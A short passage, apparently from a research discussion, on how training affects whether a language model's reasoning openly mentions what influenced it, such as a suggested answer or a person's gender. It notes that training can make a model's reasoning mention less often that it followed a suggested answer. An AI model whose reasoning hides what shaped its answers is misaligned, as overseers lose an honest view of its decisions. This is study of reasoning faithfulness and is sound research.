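Imran and colleagues didn't test demographic attributes, and the effect on openness might be different for them. If a model's reasoning often mentions that it followed a suggested answer, training can make those mentions less frequent. But if its reasoning already leaves out gender, imitation can hardly make it less open about gender, and rate matching doesn't reward it for being more open.
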